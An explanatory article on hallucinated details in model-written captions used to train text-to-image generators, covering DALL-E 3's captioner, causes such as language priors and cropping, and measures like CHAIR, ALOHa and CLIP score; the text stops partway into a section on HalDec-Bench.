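# Caption hallucinations in text-to-image training data: how often recaptioning models describe absent content, what generators learn from it, and how it is reduced

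## How training captions are rewritten by models, and what a caption hallucination is

A text-to-image model, or generator, produces an image from a written prompt. Developers train it on a very large collection of captioned images. For years, most of these captions were text that had accompanied the images on the web. Since 2023, many developers have instead used another model to describe each image in a new caption. The new captions are longer and usually better, but they occasionally describe something that is not in the image, an error researchers call a hallucination.

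### How a generator learns from captions

Most generators of the past few years are diffusion models, and a single training step is enough to show what the caption does in them. The training program takes an image from the dataset, compresses it into a smaller array of numbers and mixes in some random noise. The network receives the noisy array together with the caption and has to predict the noise. Cheng, Patel and Yang (2024), in *Precision or Recall?*, write the error that training reduces as

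$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}\left[\,\lVert \epsilon - \epsilon_\theta(z_t, t, \tau(c)) \rVert_2^2\,\right]$$

where $\epsilon$ is the noise, $z_t$ the noisy image at noise level $t$, $c$ the caption, $\tau$ a text encoder that turns the caption into vectors, and $\epsilon_\theta$ the network's prediction. Over many millions of steps the network comes to rely on any word that makes the prediction easier. If "umbrella" tends to accompany a certain curved shape, training strengthens the link between the two. To make a new picture, the network starts from pure noise and removes it bit by bit, with the user's prompt in the caption's place.

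The formula does not test whether $c$ is true of the image. The generator learns what visual content words refer to only from the image-text pairs and the text encoder, so the quality of the text matters a good deal.

### What was wrong with alt text

Alt text is text that web authors attach to an image in a page's code. Segalis, Valevski and colleagues (2023) point out in *A Picture is Worth a Thousand Words* that, under the web's accessibility guidelines, alt text is meant to convey an image's meaning and intent, which does not necessarily require describing it. A portrait's alt text may name the sitter and the photographer without mentioning clothes, pose or background.

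*Improving Image Generation with Better Captions*, by Betker, Goh and colleagues at OpenAI, gives a similar list of what web text leaves out, including the sink in a kitchen, the number and position of objects, their colours and sizes, and any writing in the image. Some web text doesn't describe the image at all. In the paper's examples, a photograph of a white bathtub came with "now at victorian plumbing.co.uk", and one of a quilt with an iron on it came with "is he finished...just about!".

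Segalis and colleagues also had human raters score the captions of 100 random images from 1 to 5 for faithfulness and completeness combined. Alt text averaged 2.9, and the longer of two kinds of model-written caption averaged 4.3. Because the scale combines the two qualities, we cannot tell whether the new captions fell short of 5 because they left things out or because they made things up.

### Recaptioning, and the case of DALL-E 3

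Recaptioning means replacing or supplementing the original text of an image dataset with captions from a captioner, a vision-language model that describes images. The idea is a little older than DALL-E 3. Google's Parti, a generator from 2022, already used model-written captions for part of its training set. Segalis and colleagues, also at Google, developed a three-step version at about the same time as OpenAI. They fine-tuned a captioner on human descriptions of 100 images, used it to caption 10 million training photographs, and then trained the generator on those photographs with their new captions.

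They trained one copy of Stable Diffusion further on the new captions and, as a control, another copy on the same photographs with their original alt text. Raters found that 48.1% of images from the copy trained on new captions followed prompts from a standard captioning dataset, compared with 33.4% for the copy trained on alt text and 29.3% for the original model. Most of the gain therefore came from the new captions rather than the extra training.

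DALL-E 3 made the method famous. OpenAI released the model to paying ChatGPT users on October 19, 2023, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI integrates its latest image generator DALL-E 3 into ChatGPT app* (2023). OpenAI's *Deprecations* page set May 12, 2026 as the date of its removal from the API. Although DALL-E 3 is now a historical system, few developers of image generators have been as open about their captioner's errors.

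Betker and colleagues built the captioner as a language model that also receives a summary of the image. Slightly simplified, training maximised

$$L(t,i)=\sum_j \log P\left(t_j \mid t_{j-k},\dots,t_{j-1};\,F(i);\,\Theta\right)$$

where $t_j$ is the $j$-th token of the caption (a word or part of one), $\Theta$ stands for the captioner's weights, and $F(i)$ is a compact representation of image $i$ from CLIP, an OpenAI model that maps images and texts into a shared space where matching pairs lie close together. The captioner thus learned to give high probability to each next word, given the words before it and the summary of the picture. It learned this from the existing image-text pairs, and it shared their main fault, a reluctance to describe details.

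The OpenAI researchers solved this by fine-tuning. They wrote a small dataset of captions that covered only the main subject of each image, and training on it produced a captioner for "short synthetic captions". A second dataset of long descriptions, covering surroundings, background, visible text, style and colour, produced a captioner for "descriptive synthetic captions". They ran both on every image they had. For the bathtub photograph, the short caption mentions a white modern tub on a wooden floor. The descriptive caption is a paragraph that mentions three pendant lights, a large window, a potted plant and a "serene and relaxing ambiance". It contains perhaps a dozen statements that a reader could check against the photograph, compared with three or four in the short one.

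The researchers kept the original captions alongside the synthetic ones. Each time the training program sampled an image, it picked one of the two captions at random, with fixed odds. They did this because a generator trained only on one captioner's output adapts to that captioner's punctuation, length and phrasing, and then does worse on prompts that people write. They did not present mixing in human-written captions as a remedy for false statements.

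The researchers tested whether synthetic captions helped by training three otherwise identical generators: one on original captions only, one on 95% short synthetic captions and one on 95% descriptive synthetic captions. Each was trained for 500,000 steps of 2,048 images. They produced 50,000 images from each generator and computed the CLIP score, which is the average cosine of the angle between CLIP's vectors for an image and its caption, multiplied by 100. Both generators trained with synthetic captions scored slightly higher than the one trained only on original captions when the test captions were original, and much higher when they were descriptive synthetic ones. The researchers concluded that there was "no downside" to training on synthetic captions.

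That conclusion is broader than the test supports. The score compares a generated image with a test caption, not a training caption with its training image, so it does not directly measure how often the captioner was wrong. It is also a single number for a whole picture and a whole text, and a wrong species name or a swapped left and right barely changes it. The experiment does show that, on average, the generators followed text better after recaptioning, and Google's controlled comparison also supports this.

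The researchers also compared mixtures containing 65%, 80%, 90% and 95% synthetic captions. The 65% mixture performed so much worse than the others that they dropped it midway, and the 95% mixture did best. DALL-E 3 itself was trained on 95% synthetic and 5% original captions. In a footnote, the researchers caution against crediting its benchmark results to the captions alone, because the system had many other improvements that nobody had tested separately.

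### What DALL-E 3's captioner got wrong

The same paper's limitations section is hard to reconcile with "no downside". DALL-E 3 was unreliable when prompts included phrases such as "to the left of", "underneath" and "behind". Betker and colleagues attribute this to the captioner, which was itself unreliable about where objects were.

"Improving Image Generation with Better Captions", the DALL-E 3 paper, reports that the captioner tended to hallucinate important details. Given a botanical drawing of a flower, it would often make up a genus and species, even when the correct name was printed on the drawing. With pictures of birds, it either invented the species or left it out. DALL-E 3 was unreliable on the same kinds of terms. The paper includes its output for the prompt "Arum dioscoridis", with no other text, among the system's common failures. Arum dioscoridis is a real plant from the eastern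 Mediterranean, with a dark, rod-shaped flower spike inside a leaf-like hood that is often mottled with purple. Given only the name, the generator has to rely on what it has learned to connect with it, and if the captioner had assigned species names more or less at random, that connection would be weak or wrong.

This account is plausible and comes from people who had access to the data, but it rests on the observation that two models fail on the same things. Betker and colleagues give no error counts for the captioner, and they did not retrain the generator on corrected captions to see whether the fault went away. Rare species also have few pictures to learn from, which could produce the same result even with accurate captions. Some of DALL-E 3's failures probably had another source. The researchers took special care to make the captioner include prominent words visible in images, but the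 generator still dropped and added letters when it drew text, and they suspected the text encoder.

### Telling hallucinations from other errors

A caption hallucination is a statement in a caption about an object, attribute, count or relation that the image does not show. A proper name that the image does not support also counts, as does the arum. Captions are checked one claim at a time, where a claim is the smallest statement that can be compared with the image on its own.

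In an invented example, a photograph shows two dogs asleep on the grass beside a wooden bench, with a red umbrella leaning against the bench and a lake in the background. A captioning model writes, "Three dogs sleep under a wooden bench in Hyde Park, with a blue umbrella and a frisbee."

| Words in the caption | Kind of error | What the photograph shows |
|---|---|---|
| "Three" | count | two dogs |
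| "under" | relation | the dogs lie beside the bench |
| "Hyde Park" | proper name | nothing that identifies the park |
| "blue" | attribute | a red umbrella |
| "a frisbee" | object | no frisbee |

The caption also doesn't mention the lake or the grass. Leaving out something visible in the image is an omission, not a hallucination. A caption that read only "two dogs asleep" would leave out nearly everything but would contain no hallucinations.

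Irrelevant alt text also differs from a hallucinated caption. "Is he finished...just about!", the alt text for an image of a quilt, makes no recognisable claim about the quilt that could be false. A hallucinated caption reads like a competent description of the image, and most of it is usually accurate.

A caption hallucination is also different from a generator's failure to follow a correct prompt. If a user types "two dogs beside a bench" and gets three dogs, the error is in the image, not the prompt. Researchers use the term "hallucination" loosely. *Qwen-Image-2.0 Technical Report* (Qwen Team, 2026), for example, uses "hallucinated content" for mistakes in generated images. False training captions may well be one cause of such mistakes, which is a good reason to use separate terms.

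Cheng and colleagues describe caption quality with two measures from information retrieval. Caption precision is the share of what the caption says that is true, and caption recall is the share of the image's content that the caption covers:

$$\text{precision} = \frac{\text{true claims}}{\text{all claims in the caption}}, \qquad \text{recall} = \frac{\text{image content the caption covers}}{\text{all content of the image}}$$

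The invented caption makes ten claims: dogs, three of them, asleep, a bench, wooden, the dogs under it, Hyde Park, an umbrella, blue, a frisbee. Five are true, so its precision is 0.5. Hallucinations lower precision. Omissions lower recall, which is harder to measure because nobody can list everything in a photograph, so Cheng and colleagues use proxies such as the number of entities a caption mentions. On 1,000 sampled captions, they found that those from the captioner BLIP-2 averaged 2.1 entities with an automatic precision score of 0.93, while those from a small model called uform averaged 6.5 with a score of 0.83.

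Proper names are hard to classify under this definition. *A Matched-Budget Audit Framework for Recaptioned Image-Text Supervision Distributions* (Oh, Park and colleagues, 2026) sorts claims into eight types (object, attribute, relation, count, style, camera, lighting and rendered text), with no separate type for names. If the dogs really were in Hyde Park, the name would be true, but the picture could not confirm it. Qwen-Image-2.0's developers deliberately add background information that is not visible in the image, in what they call knowledge captions. If the facts come from a reliable record, the captioner has not made them up, but anyone who checks the caption against the image alone will have trouble distinguishing them from hallucinations.

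Recaptioning can also remove a name that was probably right. One image in the paper by Segalis and colleagues shows a motorcycle whose alt text begins "2013 ducati monster 1100 evo diesel" and goes on to mention bedroom furniture. Their captioner's short version is "A green benelli motorcycle". Ducati and Benelli are different makers, so at least one text is wrong. The alt text seems more likely to have the right maker, because it gives a model year and engine size. By the raters' standards, the new caption may still be an improvement, because it includes a colour and leaves out the furniture.

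### Recaptioning as standard practice

In October 2026, Oh and colleagues described recaptioned datasets as "now standard" for training generators. *HunyuanImage 3.0 Technical Report* (Tencent Hunyuan Foundation Model Team, 2025) describes English and Chinese captions of about 30 to 1,000 words for nearly 5 billion images. The team supplements its captioner with one tool that reads text in the image and another that identifies named entities, and keeps only the samples whose captions agree with what the tools found. Reading text and identifying entities are close to the weak points that OpenAI had reported two years earlier.

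Zeng, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *i1*, trained an open generator at Princeton entirely on long synthetic captions. Their whole instruction to the captioner was "Describe the image in detail using one paragraph." When they compared five captioners on the same images, the choice of captioner substantially affected the finished generator. They also cropped each image to a square before captioning it, as they did for training. A captioner that sees the uncropped photograph can accurately describe something at the edge that the crop removes, which makes the caption false for the image the generator trains on.

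Newer captioners still make these errors, and public datasets often combine captions from several generations of models. In *MONET*, Aubin, Quintana and colleagues (2026) released 103.8 million image-text pairs with captions from four models. The example they print is another botanical drawing. Its original web text accurately describes a typical plant body as having roots, stems and leaves. Two of the captioners correctly mention the internodes, the stretches of stem between leaves. A third, ShareGPT4V-7B, lists a nonexistent plant part, an "intermodal cell", among the labels, apparently a misreading of "internode".

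## Why captioners describe things that are not in the image

ShareGPT4V-7B probably wrote "intermodal cell" because it misread a label. Other false statements come from the caption's earlier text, because a captioner predicts each new word partly from the words it has already generated.

### How the next word can come from the text

A captioner writes one token at a time. Liu, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Countering the Over-Reliance Trap*, write each step as

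$$y_t \sim p_\theta(y_t \mid v, x, y_{<t})$$

where $v$ is the image, $x$ the instruction, $y_{<t}$ everything written so far and $\theta$ the captioner's weights. The model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation. If the picture clearly shows what comes next, the picture usually settles the choice. If the relevant part is small, blurred or missing, the model still has to pick something, and the earlier words may make one continuation much likelier than the rest. It can end the sentence instead, but only if an ending is itself a likely continuation.

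Yu, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Is Your Text-to-Image Model Robust to Caption Noise?*, studied model-written captions for 400,000 web images. In one example from the supplement, the captioner LLaVA-v1.6 describes a box of Knox gelatine as containing four envelopes, "which are likely for mailing purposes". On a gelatine box, envelopes are the packets that hold the powder. The caption also gives a word on the box as "UNLEVELLED", presumably a misreading of "unflavored", so it seems to contain one error from the picture and one from the text.

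Yu and colleagues attribute the mailing remark to the captioner's language model, whose training text often had "envelopes" near "mailing". They call this text exposure bias, but their footnote defines that term as a mismatch between training and use. During training, the model predicts each word from correct earlier words, but when it writes a caption, it predicts from its own earlier words, which may be wrong. This mismatch helps explain why one false word can lead to another. Word association explains the mailing remark better, since "envelopes" was correct.

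### The 2018 study and what has changed since

Rohrbach, Hendricks and colleagues (2018), in *Object Hallucination in Image Captioning*, studied how much caption hallucinations come from language priors, a model's expectations about which words go together. They compared captioners' errors with the predictions of two simpler models, one that predicted objects from the image alone and one that predicted the next word from the preceding words alone. In one example, a captioner wrote "A plate of food with broccoli and a fork" for a photograph with no fork. The text-only model ranked "fork" first for that position, whereas the image-only model predicted a bowl, broccoli, a carrot and a dining table.

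The researchers then removed components from one captioner, step by step. Versions that hallucinated more tended to make errors like the text-only model's, while those that hallucinated less tended to make errors like the image-only model's. In another test, the researchers blocked a captioner from naming absent objects, and the rest of the sentence after the blocked word changed 47.3% of the time. After inventing a cat, for example, a captioner could go on to invent a chair.

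Invented objects usually suit the scene. In the 2018 captions, the word "sitting" often came before a dining table that wasn't in the image, and captions for photographs of cats tended to add a laptop. *Generating Accurate and Detailed Captions for High-Resolution Images* (2025) explains that the hallucination test POPE uses this pattern in its "adversarial" questions, which are about absent objects that often appear alongside the ones present.

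The 2018 captioners were small networks trained on short human captions, and they wrote captions averaging nine words. Newer captioners connect an image encoder to a large language model, so they can recognise far more, but they also have far more general knowledge to fill gaps with. They also write much longer captions. When Liu and colleagues asked two of them to describe the same 500 photographs in detail, 15.4% of the objects LLaVA-1.5 named were absent, compared with 9.9% for the newer Qwen2.5-VL, whose captions were about three-quarters longer.

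Language priors still matter in these models. Liu and colleagues compared LLaVA-1.5's next-word probabilities with and without the image. The image made a large difference to object words in roughly the first fifth of a caption, but its influence fell sharply in the remainder, where hallucinated objects were about ten times as common. *From Token Correction to Claim Admission* (2026) also finds more hallucinated objects in later claims. A small difference in the probabilities does not prove that the model is ignoring the image, because the earlier text may already point to the right word.

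A second test by Liu and colleagues is less open to other explanations. They asked the same model to name any element of the image in a single word or phrase, without any earlier caption text. The probabilities it gave to objects here separated real ones from invented ones with a score of 0.85, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The probabilities it gave while writing a caption scored 0.69. The model could apparently get more information from the image than its captions reflected.

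Captioners may hallucinate in long responses because they run out of things they can recognise but continue towards a description that seems complete, rather than because of length itself. Zheng, Qian and colleagues (2025) propose this explanation in *Why LVLMs Are More Prone to Hallucinations in Longer Responses*. When they gave captioners two ready-made sentences about an image and asked for other details, hallucinations came earlier in the response. The same happened when they cropped the image to about a third of its area. They measured position relative to the length of the response, so the result doesn't show whether the number of errors changed.

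Language priors explain only some of these errors. *Same Attention, Different Truths* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) examined which parts of an image LLaVA-1.5 drew on most heavily when it named an object, and found that it drew on the image about as strongly for invented objects as for real ones. The researchers then hid those parts and had the model write a new caption. In about two-thirds of cases, the false object disappeared from the caption. The model had, for example, called a round, ceramic-looking area a "bowl" and a dark, blurry rectangle a "cell phone". In the other third, the model still named the false object, such as a microwave in a kitchen that had none.

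That ratio probably overstates the share of purely visual errors. Hiding part of a picture can change a caption for other reasons, and the surrounding words may well contribute to a captioner calling a vague round shape a bowl.

### What recaptioning adds

Developers who recaption a dataset usually want long, specific descriptions, so they ask the captioner to keep writing after it has described the obvious content. *Low-hallucination Synthetic Captions for Large-Scale Vision-Language Model Pre-training* (Zhang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) reproduces the prompt Tencent gave GPT-4o, which required more than 50 words and specific names, such as "Eiffel Tower" instead of "a metal tower". The resulting captions contained many hallucinations, and the team reviewed them by hand.

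Studies disagree about how much caption length contributes to hallucination. *Brevity is the Soul of Inference Efficiency* (2026) cites a 2025 study by Lee and colleagues in which models hallucinated more in longer captions and relied more on the text they had already written. Yu and colleagues conclude that the hallucination rate does not depend on length. In their data, about 19% of the objects in ten-word texts were absent from the image, compared with 17% in LLaVA's 118-word captions. But the short texts were the images' original web descriptions, so the two groups differ in source as well as length. The longer captions also mention 6.5 objects each, compared with 2.1 in the short texts, so a similar rate still produces nearly three times as many false objects per caption.

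Instructions affect how many claims in a caption the image supports, as well as the caption's length. Oh and colleagues used the same captioner with two instructions. One simply requested a detailed caption, and the other requested text in the order of a user's prompt, from the main subject through the scene to the camera framing. In the first 64 words, the second instruction produced 3.0 to 3.6 more claims per caption that the image supported.

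Captioners risk making errors when they are prompted to name what they see. If an image shows a replica of the Eiffel Tower, "a metal tower" is correct but "Eiffel Tower" is not. The captioning prompt in *ClaimDiff-RL* (2026) calls for the names of landmarks, products and celebrities, although it also discourages unsupported speculation. A prompt in *Mage-Flow* (2026) requires named entities and an "inferred style". The captioner has to supply such details from general knowledge, which is how DALL-E 3's captioner came to invent species. *HunyuanImage 3.0 Technical Report* cites captioners' limits with "entities requiring world knowledge" as a reason for its name-finding tool.

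A caption rarely shows whether a name is a guess. In *CANVAS* (2026), a study of model-written descriptions of artworks, no more than 10% of any model's descriptions expressed uncertainty. Some descriptions identified famous works, probably correctly. But the image file names included the titles, so the researchers could not tell whether a model had recognised the painting or read the file name.

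Many developers give the captioner an image's original text or other metadata so that it doesn't have to guess. According to *Z-Image* (2025), this substantially reduced wrong names for public figures, landmarks and events, though the report gives no error counts for the comparison. The supplied text can also introduce details that the image doesn't confirm, because the captioner predicts each word partly from that text, whether or not the picture supports it.

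To prevent this, Tencent's prompt allows names from the title only if the captioner can infer them from the image. That leaves the decision to the model that makes the errors. The rule also covers only names, so it doesn't apply to the word "guide" in the prompt's sample title, "a man fishing at sunset on a lake with his guide". A photograph could show two people in a boat without showing that one is the other's guide. Both this prompt and the one in *ClaimDiff-RL* forbid the captioner to mention where the information came from, so anyone who later checks the caption can't separate what the model saw from what it copied.

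Low-resolution input is another likely cause. Zeng and colleagues, who built the i1 generator, shrank any square crop larger than 512 by 512 pixels to that size before captioning it. An object 90 pixels wide in a 3,000-pixel square would end up about 15 pixels wide. Shrinking images this much should produce more of the ambiguous patches that were captioned as bowls and phones in the experiment by Wang and colleagues. That experiment did not vary resolution, so the size of the effect is unknown.

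Long captions also tend to end with a remark about mood or purpose. In an example from the supplement to *Is Your Text-to-Image Model Robust to Caption Noise?*, the captioner Share-Captioner describes three people at a gate, including their clothes and bags, then ends by mentioning a "casual, relaxed atmosphere" and a balanced composition. A stated purpose can be plainly wrong, as with the gelatine envelopes, though a mood is hard to prove false. Several developers try to suppress such remarks. Tencent's prompt bans phrases like "gives a sense of tranquility", the prompt in *Mage-Flow* bans "beautiful" and "sad", and Z-Image's developers restrict their long captions to observable facts.

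### When a crop makes a true caption false

Sometimes a caption is correct until the training program crops out something it mentions. Cropping a 3:2 photograph to a square removes a third of it. Zeng and colleagues cite a 2023 suggestion by Podell and colleagues that such mismatches may contribute to generators drawing partial objects.

They also tested whether cropping images before captioning, as they did for i1, made a difference. They trained the same generator twice, once on captions of the full images and once on captions of the cropped and shrunken ones, all from the same captioner. They used three benchmarks to compare the results. DPG-Bench and PRISM-Bench measure how well generated images follow detailed prompts, and PRISM-Bench also measures their appearance. LongText-Bench tests whether the generator can write text in an image.

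| What the captioner saw | DPG-Bench | PRISM-Bench | LongText-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cropped and shrunken images | 83.72 | 50.8 | 0.007 |
| Full images | 83.16 | 51.3 | 0.006 |

Cropping before captioning scored slightly higher on DPG-Bench and slightly lower on PRISM-Bench. The LongText-Bench scores are too close to zero to be informative. Zeng and colleagues call the performance similar and kept the procedure mainly because it made captioning faster.

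This is weak evidence that crop mismatches are harmless. The experiment changed cropping and resolution together, so a benefit from one could have hidden harm from the other. It used only ImageNet-22K, which is organised around named objects that a central crop often keeps. It also did not measure how many captions had become false, and a benchmark average could easily miss a fault limited to objects near the edges.

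Cropping an image before captioning it may make captioners hallucinate earlier. Zheng and colleagues found this effect when a crop left less to describe, but their crops removed about two-thirds of the image, twice as much as in the 3:2 example.

### Random and systematic errors

Two captioners can make equally many errors and still produce very different training data. Take a word $w$, such as "laptop", and consider only images that do not contain the object it names. Let

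$$e_w(x)=P(\text{the caption mentions } w \mid \text{the image shows } x)$$

Errors with $w$ are random if this probability is about the same whatever the image shows, and systematic if it is clearly higher for some kinds of image. Suppose one photograph in ten shows a cat and none shows a laptop. A captioner that mentions a laptop for 1% of all photographs, whatever they show, makes random errors. One that mentions a laptop for 10% of the cat photographs and no others makes the same number of errors, but they are systematic.

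Most of the causes above should produce systematic errors, because a language prior or a captioning instruction affects similar images in much the same way. Some direct evidence supports this. In tests by Rohrbach and colleagues, furniture made up 20% to 50% of hallucinated objects, depending on the captioner. Yu and colleagues found that LLaVA-v1.6 was especially prone to errors about colour and specific features, and Share-Captioner to errors about colour and spatial relations. Misreadings of blurry patches may be closer to random, though a captioner is still more likely to mistake a pale round blur for a bowl than for a bicycle.

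Zheng and colleagues also tested whether errors recur on the same image. They captioned each image with five different prompts and counted how many of the five captions mentioned each hallucinated object. About 30% of the false mentions were of objects named in only one caption. This count makes repetition look more common than a count of distinct objects would, because it includes an object once for every caption that names it. If each object were counted once, roughly half to two-thirds would have appeared in only one caption.

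An error that recurs in captions of one image is not necessarily systematic across images, since a captioner could misread the same odd shadow every time. But recurrence limits what developers gain by sampling several captions per image from one model. Zeng and colleagues generated five captions per image for many of their datasets. This adds variety and reduces the weight of mistakes that appear in only one caption, but not of those that appear in all five.

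## How caption hallucinations are measured

To compare captioners, researchers must choose whether to count false objects, false claims, false sentences, or captions with any error. The same caption may pass by one measure and fail by another.

### Units of measurement

Rohrbach and colleagues introduced CHAIR, short for Caption Hallucination Assessment with Image Relevance, in their 2018 study. It has a version per object and a version per caption:

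$$\text{CHAIR}_i = \frac{\text{absent objects named}}{\text{all objects named}}, \qquad \text{CHAIR}_s = \frac{\text{captions naming an absent object}}{\text{all captions}}$$

The $s$ stands for "sentence", because each caption in that study was a single sentence. Two broader measures cover every kind of claim, including colours, counts and positions:

$$\text{claim error rate} = \frac{\text{false claims}}{\text{all checked claims}}, \qquad \text{clean-caption rate} = \frac{\text{captions with no false claim}}{\text{all captions}}$$

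Zhang and colleagues at Tencent also report a more lenient figure, the share of captions with at most two false details.

In an invented example, a photograph shows two dogs asleep beside a wooden bench, with a red umbrella. A captioner writes, "Two dogs sleep beside a bench with a blue umbrella and a lantern." The caption contains eight claims: dogs, two of them, asleep, a bench, the dogs beside it, an umbrella, its blue colour, and a lantern. The last two are false. CHAIR does not count the lantern as an error because it covers only 80 kinds of object, and lanterns are not among them. The last column of the table shows the scores if the caption mentions a frisbee, which CHAIR does cover, instead of a lantern.

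| Measure | Caption with a lantern | Caption with a frisbee |
|---|---|---|
| CHAIR per object | 0 of 3 (0%) | 1 of 4 (25%) |
| CHAIR per caption | 0% | 100% |
| Claim error rate | 2 of 8 (25%) | 2 of 8 (25%) |
| Clean-caption rate | 0% | 0% |
| At most two false details | passes | passes |
| Share of false words | 2 of 13 (15%) | 2 of 13 (15%) |

A developer could truthfully report that the first caption has no hallucinated objects by CHAIR, or that a quarter of its claims are false. The claim error rate also depends on how finely someone divides the text. If "two dogs" and "blue umbrella" count as one claim each, two of the six claims are false, or 33%.

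The clean-caption rate also depends heavily on length. If each claim had the same independent chance $e$ of being false, a caption with $n$ claims would be clean with probability $(1-e)^n$. At an error rate of 5%, 66% of captions with eight claims would be clean, compared with 36% of those with twenty. Real errors tend to cluster in the same captions, so the true rate for long captions should be somewhat higher, but short captions are still much more likely to be clean. Zhang and colleagues make this point about CapsFusion, a dataset whose brief captions have a fairly high clean-caption rate.

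### Matching words to annotated objects

CHAIR works on photographs from COCO, a dataset in which people have outlined and labelled objects of 80 kinds and written captions for each image. A program splits the model's caption into words, makes plurals singular and uses a list of synonyms to map words to the 80 kinds, so that "player" counts as a person. It handles compounds such as "hot dog" separately, so that they don't count as a dog. It then lists the objects in the photograph, using both the labels and the human captions. Any object in the model's caption that isn't on this list counts as hallucinated.

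Both COCO's labels and people's captions matter because each omits some objects. The labels include dining tables but not coffee tables, though people call both "tables", and the captions leave out many visible objects. When Rohrbach and colleagues used only one source, the program counted more real objects as hallucinations.

In the first results from CHAIR, 7.4% to 17.7% of captions named an absent object, depending on the captioner. Older measures, which compare a caption's wording with that of human captions, could miss such errors. For a photograph of a woman on the phone, one captioner added that she was "sitting on a bench", but there was no bench. By CHAIR, one of the caption's three objects was false. On CIDEr, a standard measure of wording similarity, the caption scored 0.87, while a correct one without the bench scored only 0.54. Training captioners to maximise CIDEr often made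 them hallucinate more. For one model, the share of captions with an absent object rose from 8.4% to 13.6%.

The list of 80 objects is CHAIR's main limit. Petryk, Chan and colleagues (2024), in *ALOHa*, replaced it with a language model, which extracts the objects from the caption and from human reference captions. An object detector adds what it finds in the image. The method ignores objects that the caption hedges, as in "possibly a frisbee". A text-embedding model then turns each object phrase into a vector, and an algorithm pairs the caption's objects with the reference objects so that the total similarity is as high as possible. Each object's score, $\text{ALOHa}_o$, is its similarity to its partner, and the caption receives the lowest of these scores:

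$$\text{ALOHa} = \min_{c \in C}\, \text{ALOHa}_o(c)$$

where $C$ is the set of objects in the caption. Because of the minimum, ten correct objects can't make up for one invented one. The scores are also graded: calling a dog a wolf costs less than calling it a potato.

ALOHa correctly identified a hallucinated object in 20.3% of the expert-labelled captions that had errors, compared with 6.7% for CHAIR. Both figures are low partly because some of the errors were wrong verbs or relations, which neither method covers. When one COCO object in a caption was swapped for a similar one, CHAIR found the swap 79% of the time and ALOHa 40%. On images with objects outside COCO's categories, ALOHa found 45% and CHAIR 14%.

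Both methods work best with good human captions for comparison. Developers who recaption millions of web images don't have those.

### Asking a model about each claim

Claim-based scoring doesn't need reference captions. A language model divides the caption into separate claims. A vision-language model then judges whether each claim is true of the image, one claim at a time, and a program counts the verdicts. Zhang and colleagues used GPT-4o as both models. Yu and colleagues had GPT-4o extract only the objects from the caption and then asked it three times whether each one was in the image. *Where Do Long Captions Fail?* (2026) lists several published metrics of this kind, including FaithScore, which checks claims, and DCScore, which breaks captions into "primitive units".

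This approach works for any image and can cover colours and positions as well as objects. But the judge makes mistakes of its own, and they affect the result. If the true claim error rate is $e$, the judge catches a share $s$ of false claims and wrongly rejects a share $f$ of true ones, the measured rate is

$$\hat{e} = s\,e + f\,(1-e)$$

Suppose a judge catches 70% of false claims ($s = 0.70$) and rejects 5% of true ones ($f = 0.05$). It would report an error rate of 8.25% for a captioner whose true rate is 5%, and more than half of the claims it rejected would be true. It would report 21.25% for a captioner whose true rate is 25%. The second captioner's error rate is five times the first's, but would appear to be only 2.6 times as high. Researchers need human labels to estimate $s$ and $f$.

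### What human annotators mark

Annotators can judge whole sentences or mark the exact words that are wrong. *HalDec-Bench* (Saito, Shinoda and colleagues, 2026) mainly uses sentences, because people disagree more about where an error begins and ends than about whether a sentence is wrong. If a caption puts a dog under a bench instead of beside it, one annotator may mark "under" and another "under a bench". The benchmark's annotators labelled each sentence correct, incorrect or unknown. They used "unknown" for objects too small to recognise and claims about things like smell or wind, and the researchers left these sentences out of their statistics.

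Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used another method in *DetailVerifyBench* to identify the exact words that were wrong. Annotators corrected the errors in a caption while keeping its structure and vocabulary, and a program compared the two versions to find the changed words. The researchers paid 17 yuan for a caption that contained an error and 12 yuan for one that didn't, so checking a million captions would cost at least 12 million yuan. The higher rate rewards careful reading, though it could also encourage annotators to find errors that aren't there. Annotators also checked one another's work, and the researchers sent back any batch that fell below a 97% acceptance threshold.

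### Why CLIP score barely registers one false detail

CLIP score takes far fewer resources to compute, but *CapProbe* (2026) points out that a single number cannot show which part of a caption is wrong. Changing "red" to "blue" in a long caption leaves most of the text still matching the image, so the text's vector may hardly change.

Much of a long caption may not enter the vector. CLIP's text encoder accepts at most 77 tokens, which *CLIP Is Shortsighted* (Lavoie, Mahmoud and colleagues, 2026) equates to about three or four sentences. Captions in the ShareGPT4V dataset average 169 tokens. If a program cuts off a caption of that length at the limit, a false statement in its second half has no effect on the score.

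Even within the limit, CLIP makes little use of later words. *Long-CLIP* (2024) found that CLIP's matching of images with captions improved only slowly as captions grew beyond 20 tokens. CLIP's performance fell when Lavoie and colleagues pushed the informative words back by putting copies of "This is a photo." in front of captions. Models with a longer limit have a similar weakness. Swapping a caption's first and fourth sentences reduced the retrieval performance of Long-CLIP, a version of CLIP modified for long text, by 9.7%.

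*Do Vision Encoders Truly Explain Object Hallucination?* (2025) proposes a finer version of the score, which averages the CLIP score of the whole text $s$ with the score of each of its $N$ nouns $n_i$:

$$\text{F-CLIPScore}(s) = \frac{\text{CLIPScore}(s) + \sum_{i=1}^{N} \text{CLIPScore}(n_i)}{N+1}$$

This gives every noun some weight, but averaging still dilutes a single error. In a text with 20 nouns, a drop of 0.1 in one noun's score lowers the total by less than 0.005, not counting any change in the whole-text score. ALOHa avoids this dilution by using the minimum score.

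CLIP can detect some false details. *When More Words Say Less* (2026) used GPT-4o-mini to change one detail in each of 37 accurate captions so that it contradicted the original. The captions' average rank on a CLIP-based measure of how specific they were to their images worsened from 17 to 31. Averaging over many captions can therefore reveal errors that would be hard to detect in a single caption, at least when the errors are deliberate contradictions. Yu and colleagues, whose data contained more natural errors, concluded that CLIP score may be inadequate when errors are subtle and infrequent.

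### HalDec-Bench

HalDec-Bench, called AlignBench in an earlier version, is the broadest test of whether models can find such errors. It contains about 104,300 sentences that people judged correct or incorrect, 93,180 of them from ten captioners. Six of the captioners described about 2,000 images each, and the other four described about 500 each. The researchers took the images from COCO and CC12M, a collection of web images, and sorted them into 12 types.

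The remaining 11,157 sentences are prompts that the researchers gave to five image generators, so any mismatch between a sentence and its image was an error in the image. Stable Diffusion 3.5 depicted 66% of these sentences incorrectly, compared with 9% for Gemini 3 Pro Image.

The table lists each captioner's errors, and its last two columns show how well two strong models detected them. Each model received the image and one sentence, and scored the sentence's correctness from 0 to 100. The columns give how often a correct sentence scored higher than an incorrect one, where 50 is chance and 100 is perfect separation.
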